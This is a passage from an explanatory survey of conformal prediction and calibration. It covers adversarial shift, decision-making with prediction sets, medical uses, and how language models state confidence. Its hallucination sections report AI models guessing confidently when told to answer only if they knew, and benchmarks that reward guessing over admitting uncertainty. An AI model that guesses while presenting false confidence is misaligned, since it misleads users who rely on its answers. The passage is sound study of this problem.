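A fraudster may well study a bank's model before acting, unlike counties, which don't time their reports to mislead a model. Weighted conformal prediction isn't designed for this. Its standard version requires that the new population not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. In 2022 Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended the weights to a case where the new population does depend on those data, because researchers use a model to choose what to test next. Those researchers control how the new cases are chosen, but a bank doesn't know how a fraudster will choose.

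Another approach is to limit how far the new population can differ from the old one. In 2020 Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed prediction sets that keep their coverage for every new population within a chosen distance. In a simple version, any kind of case can become up to $\Gamma$ times as common as before. As with protecting every large group, running the ordinary method at a stricter level is enough. Here that level is $1-\alpha/\Gamma$.

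In the hospital, older patients became four times as common, so this method would run at 97.5% instead of 90%. That gives a threshold of 17.5 points, the same as reweighting. The two methods match here because every patient the original threshold missed was older, which makes this the worst shift possible within the limit. For a milder shift, the sets would be larger than necessary. But the hospital needs only an upper limit on the shift, and the relation between features and outcomes may change too, as long as no combination of the two becomes more than four times as common.

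| Method | What the user must know | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | The weights, and that outcomes still depend on features in the same way | Break the guarantee by changing how outcomes depend on features |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true answer after each prediction | Choose every answer, but not change the long-run error rate |
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | Roughly which past cases resemble the new one | Cause a loss that grows with the distance |
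| A limit on the shift | How large the shift can be | Choose any shift within the limit |

Barber and colleagues also consider an opponent who can corrupt part of the data. Their main bound adds to the target error rate, so an increase of 2 percentage points takes a 10% rate to 12% but triples a 1% rate. In this setting, they give a bound that multiplies the target rate instead, which is better when the target is very low. This second bound needs stronger assumptions, including a training method that ignores the order of the data.

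Only adaptive conformal inference places no restrictions on the opponent. The 2026 draft of the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues also covers adversarial sequences, in its chapter on online prediction, where cases arrive one after another. But adaptive conformal inference guarantees only a long-run average error rate, so an opponent can concentrate the errors in one stretch. With $\gamma = 0.005$ and a 90% coverage target, a fraudster could behave exactly as the model predicts for 1,800 transactions, until $\alpha_t$ reaches 1 and the prediction sets have shrunk to almost nothing. The next 223 sets could all miss the true answer before the method starts to include every answer. The error rate over all 2,023 transactions would be 11%, close to the 10% target.

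## Whether the guarantees help people decide, 2020 to 2026

A doctor given a probability of "30%" or a prediction set of "B or D" still has to choose a treatment. If the probabilities are calibrated, the doctor should act as if they were true, as in the umbrella example. With prediction sets, the best choice depends on the doctor's goal, and in 2024 researchers publicly debated whether such sets help anyone decide.

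### Acting as if the forecast were true

Suppose a drug prevents a complication. Its side effects cause 1 unit of harm, and the complication causes 5. Without the drug, a patient whose risk of the complication is $p$ has an expected harm of $5p$, so treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 20%. A calibrated model predicts a risk of 10% for 400 patients, 30% for another 400 and 60% for 200.

| Rule | Patients treated | Complications | Total cost |
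|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Treat everybody | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Treat only at 60% | 200 | 160 | 1,000 |
| Treat above 20% | 600 | 40 | 800 |

If forecasts are calibrated, no rule that uses only the forecast can do better than acting as if it were each patient's true risk. Such a rule can't distinguish between the 400 patients with a 30% forecast, so it must treat all of them, none of them or a random selection. Calibration means that 30% of them would have the complication without treatment. The average loss per patient is therefore 1.5 for waiting and 1 for treating, with a random selection falling in between. Treating them all is best, just as it would be if each patient's risk were exactly 30%. The same argument works for every forecast and any losses. A doctor can still do better by using information the forecast leaves out, such as a new blood test.

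The damage from miscalibration depends on whether the error moves the forecast across the treatment threshold. Suppose the model predicts a 15% risk for the middle group, whose actual risk is 30%. A doctor who trusts the forecast waits, and that group's cost rises from 400 to 600. If the model predicts 45% instead, the doctor treats them as before and the cost stays at 400. The calibration error is 6 percentage points in both cases.

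Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by how much it harms the decisions of people who rely on the forecasts. Their "calibration decision loss" is the most that a user who trusts the forecasts could gain in average payoff, in any decision problem, if the forecasts were corrected. They consider only problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, so that the losses are comparable.

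In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% and 80% of those days, respectively. The calibration error is 20 percentage points. Suppose matching the umbrella to the weather is worth 1 to a walker, and failing to match it is worth 0. A walker who trusts the forecasts loses nothing, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices. If the walker can also take a bus that is worth 0.61 in any weather, trusting the forecasts loses 0.19 a day. On a 40% day, walking without an umbrella seems to be worth 0.6, so the walker takes the bus, although walking would actually have been worth 0.8. The same happens on 60% days for walking with an umbrella.

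Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the calibration error and twice that error, or between 0.04 and 0.4 in this example. They also give a randomized forecasting procedure whose expected decision loss over $T$ days shrinks like $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of weather. Qiao and Valiant's lower bound, of order $T^{-0.472}$, rules out such a rate for ordinary calibration error. Forecasters can therefore protect every decision-maker without reducing calibration error equally fast. The difference in rates has no practical importance because the new rate, ignoring constants, drops below the old bound only after about $10^{81}$ days.

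### Weaker promises and cautious people

A hospital with a single decision to make does not need full calibration. It can manage if the forecasts are right on average among the 600 patients above the 20% threshold and, separately, among the 400 below it. Forecasts that are right on average within each group of patients who get the same recommended action are called decision-calibrated.

The true rates in the two upper groups might then be 15% and 90% instead of 30% and 60%. The average over the 600 patients is still 40%, and following the forecasts still costs 800. A hospital that knew the true rates would leave the 15% group untreated, which would reduce the cost to 700. But this hospital doesn't know them, and if the forecasts are exactly right, leaving the group with the 30% forecast untreated costs 1,000.

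A cautious hospital, meaning one that wants the lowest worst-case cost (a minimax rule), should therefore follow the forecasts. Following them costs 800 in every situation consistent with the guarantee. In one of those situations every forecast is exactly right, and no other rule costs less than 800 there, so no other rule can have a better worst case.

With an even weaker guarantee, trusting the forecast and planning for the worst case can lead to different decisions. Suppose a patient's forecast is 15%, but the hospital knows only that the complication rate among such patients is between 10% and 30%. A hospital that trusts the forecast waits. A cautious hospital treats, because at a 30% rate the average loss per patient is 1.5 from waiting and 1 from treating. If the true rate is 10%, the cautious hospital still loses 1 per patient by treating, when it would have lost 0.5 by waiting.

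*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues) proves that prediction sets are the best way to express uncertainty for cautious people who optimize their "value at risk", the result they can count on with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (Wang and Dobriban, 2026) considers someone who instead wants the lowest expected loss under the worst probability distribution that fits the coverage guarantee. Wang and Dobriban's rule weighs the worst loss inside the set against a penalty for losses outside it.

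The two aims can lead to different treatments for the same patient. Suppose the set is "B or D". Drug 1 has a loss of 2 if the patient has either disease and 50 otherwise, while drug 2 has losses of 4 and 5. A doctor who wants the smallest loss that will hold with 90% probability picks drug 1. A doctor who minimizes the worst-case expected loss picks drug 2, because

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 50 = 6.8 \quad\text{but}\quad 0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5 = 4.1.$$

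This arithmetic assumes that 90% of the patients who receive the set "B or D" have B or D. Marginal coverage doesn't guarantee that. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the value of conformal sets to human decision-makers as "elusive", because it is unclear how coverage relates to what people want to achieve.

### The dispute of 2024

Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher, had made this complaint more bluntly in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman summarizes his case and replies to it in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

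Some of Recht's objections concern known mathematical limits. The guarantee doesn't apply to an individual patient, and unless the calibration set is large, the actual coverage of the particular intervals in use can differ considerably from the guaranteed level. The guarantee can also be worthless, since split conformal prediction can guarantee 95% coverage from two calibration cases by returning every possible answer.

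Recht also points out that decisions can break exchangeability. Suppose a hospital calibrates its intervals on patients who received no drug, and doctors then start prescribing the drug to anyone whose interval looks alarming. Those patients' outcomes no longer resemble the ones in the calibration set, so the guarantee applies less as doctors rely more on the intervals.

Hullman accepts all of these limitations, though she thinks Recht overlooks methods that guarantee coverage within groups or for each class of answer. John Cherian, one of the statisticians behind the weight-function method and the 2024 election model, responded on the calibration set in *On conformal prediction* and conceded a good deal. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, leaving out the "+1" in the split conformal formula lowers average coverage by about 0.9 percentage points, while random variation in which cases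 are drawn moves actual coverage by about 3. With 10,000 cases, the two figures are about 0.01 and 0.3 points. The exact guarantee in conformal papers therefore comes from a correction much smaller than the error that remains.

Cherian concludes that the real contribution of split conformal prediction is the choice of score and the use of separate calibration data. The finite-sample correction still matters for very high coverage targets. With 100 calibration cases and a 99% target, omitting it would raise the average error rate from about 1% to 2%.

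He left coverage for individual cases to a later post but questioned whether it is always the right goal. If a photograph's pixels determine its label, the label isn't random once the photograph is known. A fixed method's set for that photograph then either contains the label or doesn't, so at least 90% coverage for every photograph would require sets that always contain the label.

Recht's other main objection is that the guarantees add little when people can correct a bad decision later. In that case, he argues, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and a single prediction followed by further action is nearly enough. This can't be true of every decision. In a comment under Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a forecast that gives a candidate 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose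 would be a terrible summary, since with normally distributed errors the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning. Another commenter notes that people can make better decisions after a wrong diagnosis, but usually from a worse set of options.

Hullman gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses skin conditions with help from a neural network. Seeing a set of possible diagnoses might remind a hurried doctor of one they had overlooked, or it might distract them with irrelevant ones. The size of the set also gives the doctor some idea of how uncertain the model is. She argues that judging whether the set helps requires looking at a specific decision and at what the doctor would see instead, such as the model's top few answers with no guarantee.

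In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) examines why statistical rules so often outperform clinicians, a finding associated with the psychologist Paul Meehl. He argues that this is partly because researchers evaluate individual predictions and decisions only on average. This bears on the complaint about averages, because a hospital that judges its doctors this way has some reason to care about average coverage, even if each patient has less reason to.

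### People given prediction sets

Hullman's laboratory had tested the question in an experiment called *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, which Hullman describes in a second post. Participants labelled images in one of four conditions:

- no help from the model
- the model's top answer, with its probability
- the model's top ten answers, with their probabilities
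- a split conformal prediction set with 95% coverage

Some images resembled the model's training data, and the researchers altered others so they did not. They measured how often people chose the right label and how far wrong answers were from the right label in a hierarchy of concepts, where a dog breed is closer to another dog breed than to a vehicle.

On familiar images, prediction sets helped little more than the model's top answer or top ten answers, and for some kinds of image they lowered accuracy. On altered images, people were slightly more accurate with the sets than with either alternative, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy altered images and 61 for hard ones, and sometimes had more than 100. People were generally less accurate than the model, and a person with the model's help beat the model alone in only a few cases.

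The advantage on altered images may only reflect how often each list contained the right label. Across all the altered images the researchers generated, the sets contained it more than 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for the top ten and 43% for the top answer. For the images people saw, the figures were 95%, 83% and 70%. The sets shown still met their target, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people trust a guarantee that has failed. Hullman says she would have liked to test this, but the researchers would have had to cherry-pick images.

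Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found a clearer benefit in a preregistered randomized trial, which one of them summarized in a comment under Hullman's first post. People were significantly more accurate, in the statistical sense, when they saw conformal sets than when they saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee.

These results are compatible because the two teams compared conformal sets with different things. Cresswell and colleagues held the coverage guarantee constant, so their trial isolates the benefit of making sets shorter for easy cases and longer for hard ones. Hullman's team compared sets with displays that contained the right answer less often but also showed the model's probabilities. Their sets were long even for easy familiar images, averaging about 11 labels, which is no shorter than the top-ten list, and they averaged 30 for hard familiar images. A conformal set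 can therefore help people more than an equally reliable list of fixed length without helping them more than a single good answer shown with its probability.

Both experiments also measured accuracy, which weights all mistakes equally. In the treat-or-wait example, a missed complication is five times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and a display that improves accuracy could still lead doctors to miss more complications. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, but physicians are hard to recruit.

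### A second opinion on lung cancer

Medical researchers have taken up conformal prediction with enthusiasm, partly because doctors already think in lists of possible diagnoses, but some papers misdescribe it. Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* cites a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that credits the method with "personalized measures of uncertainty", although it guarantees coverage only on average over patients. Other papers describe the nonconformity score as a measure of how unusual a patient is, as if it could detect distribution shift. Hullman also finds papers that make the opposite mistake and dismiss every conformal method because the simplest one guarantees only marginal coverage.

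TRUECAM shows why a hospital can't rely on the conformal step to detect unusual patients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, built the system to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in microscope slides. It gives an answer if the prediction set contains one type, and abstains, leaving the case to a pathologist, if the set contains both. The conformal step guarantees marginal coverage only for patients like those in the calibration set.

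With one neural network and a 95% target, TRUECAM reduced the number of misclassified patients in a test from 14 to fewer than 4, and it made no prediction for about 15 patients. Not all of this improvement came from conformal prediction, because TRUECAM also changes the network and discards uninformative parts of each slide, which made the underlying predictions more accurate.

Since a set with both types can't be wrong, every error falls on a patient who received a definite answer. The error rate among definite answers can therefore exceed the target error rate for all patients. Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 99% target, one version of the system was wrong for 1.9% of the patients to whom it gave a definite answer. That is far better than the same model without conformal prediction, which was wrong for about one patient in eight. But a pathologist who read "99%" as the reliability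 of each definite answer would expect about half as many errors as actually occur.

The guarantee also failed when the researchers mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, such as bladder cancer. Coverage fell to 47.8%, close to the expected 47.5%, because neither lung cancer type is the right answer for half of the patients and coverage for the other half is 95%. TRUECAM therefore screens slides before classifying them. With the best screening score for this network, catching 99% of the slides of other cancers meant also rejecting 39% of the lung cancer slides. A further adjustment brought coverage back to about 95% with less strict screening, but it did so by abstaining more often.

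Zhang and colleagues didn't test any clinical decisions. No pathologist worked with the system's answers or took over the cases it abstained on, and the researchers say the effect on patients remains unclear. A pathologist might overrule a correct answer, or might do no better than the system on the cases that were hard for it.

### A radiation dose for every point in the body

A radiotherapy plan sets a dose for each voxel, a small cube of the patient's body. Planners can use a model trained on earlier plans to predict what dose distribution is achievable for a new patient. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, put intervals around such predictions, using a public dataset of 340 patients with head and neck cancer. The model was trained and tuned on 240 of them. The researchers repeatedly split the other 100 at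 random into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing.

Each patient has a huge number of voxels, but the voxels are not exchangeable, so the researchers couldn't treat each one as a calibration case. Instead, they gave each patient a single score, defined in one of two ways. The first is the largest error in any of the patient's voxels, which guarantees that for at least 90% of patients, the intervals will contain the dose in every voxel. The second is the error that 90% of the patient's voxels don't exceed, which guarantees that at least 90% of patients will have at least 90% of their voxels covered.

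Both versions met their targets on average, but the first was nearly useless because its intervals were so wide. In the organs that doctors want to spare, its typical interval was 56 gray (the unit of radiation dose) wide, on a scale from 0 to 80. A single badly predicted voxel is enough to give a patient a high score, and high scores widen the intervals everywhere.

The second version reduced the typical width to about 18 gray, but it allows the doses in a tenth of a patient's voxels to fall outside their intervals, and those voxels could all be in one vital organ. The researchers therefore also calibrated separately for the tumour targets, the organs to be spared and the rest of the body. This narrowed the intervals to 8.6 gray in the targets and 15.4 in the organs. The prescribed doses for the targets were 56, 63 and 70 gray, so even the 8.6-gray interval is wider than the 7-gray step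 between prescriptions. Each region has its own 90% guarantee, but the chance that all three hold for the same patient could be as low as 70%. The organs also share one guarantee, so poor coverage in a small organ could go unnoticed.

The guarantee applies to patients like those in the dataset. With only 50 calibration patients, true coverage varies by about 4 percentage points from one calibration set to another, the problem Kladny and colleagues criticized.

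Brodeur and colleagues reported coverage and interval widths but didn't test whether the intervals changed or improved anyone's treatment plan. They suggest that wide intervals could flag patients who need closer review, but explain why a wide interval doesn't necessarily mean a bad prediction. A doctor may have to sacrifice one of a patient's two parotid glands, which produce saliva, to spare the other. One acceptable plan gives the left gland a high dose and the right a low one, and another does the reverse. Intervals that allow for both plans must include low and high doses for each gland, so they also allow a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would choose.

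## How well language models state their confidence, 2022 to 2026

A calibration set can correct the numbers that TRUECAM and the radiation-dose model output. A language model instead outputs text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so anyone who wants to know how far to trust its answer must first get a probability for that answer.

### Where the probability comes from

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. Open-ended questions are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. One solution is to sample many answers to the same question and count how many agree. Another is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number,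 such as "85%". Stated confidence takes only one query, and it works for commercial models whose makers don't reveal token probabilities.

Token probabilities can be a misleading measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers. If the model has already written that C must be right, the token "C" is nearly certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in most cases.

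### Before and after chat training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They took the probability the model assigned to "(A)" as its confidence in the answer. They used each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. A model with 52 billion parameters was quite well calibrated on this task.

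"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (2022) reported that its models looked very poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write answers that people prefer. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. That temperature lowers a 95% probability on one of two options to 76%.

In 2023, OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test got worse after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) reprints the calibration curves.

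The chat format may be partly responsible for chat-trained models' overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested these models only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models assign significantly higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

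### Calibration over meanings

Pretraining a base model to predict the next token encourages calibrated token probabilities, but does not obviously encourage calibrated confidence in whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests whether base models have this second kind of calibration by sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 amount to "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model is semantically calibrated, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where that answer makes up 70% of the samples.

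The proposed explanation, like the one for multicalibration's small gains, is that training has already removed the errors that are easy to correct. For example, suppose a model's most common answer has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probabilities of all the strings that express that answer until they total 60% would cut the log loss from 0.696 to 0.673 per question.

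This adjustment is only easy if the model can make it from the first token. When it starts a sentence with "The" or "It's", its probabilities must already reflect how likely the sentence is to end in Paris. The model must therefore be able to predict its own answer, even if it doesn't know the right one. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would bring any gain. The claim that pretraining finds every easy gain is a plausible assumption.

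The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't extend to models trained with reinforcement learning, which maximizes a reward instead of minimizing log loss, or to models that work through a problem step by step and can't predict their answer in advance. More than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, were largely consistent with the theory. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many chat-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

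Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give various wrong answers, the most common answer is right but its confidence is only 60%.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated base model must sometimes state falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose half of the lunch reports in the training data describe a lunch mentioned only once. New reports resemble the old ones, so about half of the new reports will describe lunches that the training data never mentioned. This is the Good–Turing estimate from 1953.

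A model that imitates such text will therefore describe unfamiliar lunches about half the time. Nearly all these descriptions will be false, because the model can't distinguish the lunches that took place from the far more numerous possible lunches that didn't.

The proof doesn't need a perfect imitation, only calibration of an unusual kind. Among statements that the model generates with probability $z$, the average probability in real text must also be $z$. With $n$ training documents, Kalai and Vempala show that, with probability at least 99%,

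$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; \text{once-seen share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{true statements}}{\text{false statements}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The term before it is tiny for lunches but 82 points for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, so this version of the bound is nearly useless there.

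The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all the training data are true and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. The first two assumptions unrealistically favour the model, so they don't weaken the conclusion much. The third matters more, because patterns in what people eat would let a model guess better. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without assuming that unseen statements are equally likely to appear in future text, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) also found that the effects of once-seen facts and miscalibration varied considerably between models and datasets, so the bound can't reliably predict a real model's error rate.

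The theorem also does not make falsehoods inevitable. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published articles, which tend to appear many times in training data, or to get arithmetic wrong. Later training can also reduce falsehoods while making the model less calibrated. The theorem concerns how often a model generates a statement, not the confidence it states. A model that gave a birthday "with 0.3% confidence", or declined to answer, could be perfectly calibrated in the everyday sense without misleading anyone.

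### Tests that reward guessing

Chat models often guess when they could decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper extends the earlier argument to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can sort statements by accepting those it gives a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model is calibrated at that threshold and false statements far outnumber true ones, its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter. This version applies to birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the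 training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive later training largely because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 28.

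Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored. They argue that adding a few specialized tests for false statements wouldn't be enough if every other test still rewarded guessing.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training can have the same fault as testing. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier score:

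$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating its actual probability of being right ($q = p$). Its expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

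Using the Brier score alone would let a model avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. Log loss would have the same problem even with the reward for correctness, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule must be bounded, as the Brier score is.

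Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. With the ordinary reward, its accuracy was 63.0% and its calibration error was 37 points, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, its accuracy was 62.1% and its calibration error was 3 points. On mathematics, the new reward reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10 with almost no change in accuracy.

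On six unfamiliar datasets, the model trained on paragraphs had a calibration error of 21 points, compared with 46 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 40 for the base model. A separate classifier, trained to predict when the ordinary model was right, had an error of 24 points. It therefore achieved most of the improvement in calibration error without the new reward, but it required running two models and was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The new model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

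One reason may be that reinforcement learning trains a model only on the outputs it produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. The training signal for a number is proportional to how often the model states it, so rarely stated numbers get little signal. When Wang and colleagues trained one of these models with the reward of Damani and colleagues, its calibration error fell, but it got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

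Their remedy is an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, but train it on the reasoning only from right answers. This stage reduced calibration error after reinforcement learning from 14.5 points to 8.6 on eight mathematics tests and from 31.2 to 18.2 on eight other tests, with slightly higher accuracy.

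### ConfidenceBench

Commercial models vary widely in how well they state their confidence. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability. The questions came in four equal groups:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
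- calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day

A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse. The table shows these five models, along with the best performers and one model from the middle. The last column gives the score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

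| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error (points) | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 9.6 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12.4 | 0.220 |
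| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 19.8 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 18.8 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 16.9 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 | 0.247 |

Scoring worse than the guesser is weak evidence of miscalibration. The uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score is largest for a model that is right half the time. Such a model would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 50% confidence, but its Brier score would still be 0.25. Of the five models, only Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by stating the same confidence every time.

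ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially", partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, isn't the best calibrated. By the Brier score this doesn't hold up. Gemini and Opus 4.6 tie to three decimal places, and their scores vary between runs by much more than whatever difference the rounding hides. The score also rewards accuracy, so it couldn't cleanly separate the two qualities anyway.

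The other columns support a weaker version of the claim. Opus matched Gemini's score with fewer right answers, so its stated probabilities must have been more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about equally accurate, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. Across all 15 models, however, the more accurate models were usually better calibrated, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between high accuracy and low calibration error.

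### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. To see how difficulty affects this gap, they built a test called LifeEval. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25, and asks for his likely age at death and the probability that this guess is within five years of the correct age. Official life tables give the true probability. The researchers vary the difficulty by changing the five-year margin, which keeps the subject the same.

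With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not by enough. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

On LifeEval, models that reason at length had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for ordinary chat models. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the check found almost none in two Claude reasoning models that also had lower calibration errors than every chat model. The hard–easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers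 with no sign of memorization.

On LifeEval alone, a user could correct the stated confidences by spreading them further apart, so that 34% became 10% and 80% became 92%. The same correction wouldn't work elsewhere, because the relationship between stated confidence and accuracy depends on the type of question. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 79% on reading questions from a college entrance exam and was right on 93% of them. On logic puzzles from a law school exam, it stated 86% and was right on 36%.

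### Newer models and ordinary prose

Evidence on newer models is limited. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 4.8 points for Claude and 2.9 for DeepSeek, and it separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96. These figures are rough because Claude made only eight mistakes and DeepSeek nine. The questions were also easy, so the test was not demanding.

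Agreement between samples was a worse guide, because in six of the 17 cases three further samples all repeated the same mistake. But rewording the question about an answer, without changing its meaning, moved the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. Meyer and colleagues also checked every answer marked wrong and found that seven were right. Such grading errors look like overconfidence and can make a well-calibrated model seem badly calibrated.

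Most users never ask a model for a numerical confidence, so they can judge how confident it is only from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but an error rate of 40% means that the absence of a hedge is little reassurance. Some of the questions left out information that the model needed, such as whom or what they were about. Models attempted 471 answers to these questions, and only 27 of those answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

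## Guarantees on what language models write, since 2021

If an answer's wording doesn't show which parts are false, a developer can try to remove the doubtful parts before anyone reads it. A guarantee on the result may need a finer measure of error than coverage, which counts each case as either right or wrong, although a biography with one false date among twenty true statements is only partly wrong, as is a tumour outline that misses a few pixels.

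### From coverage to other errors

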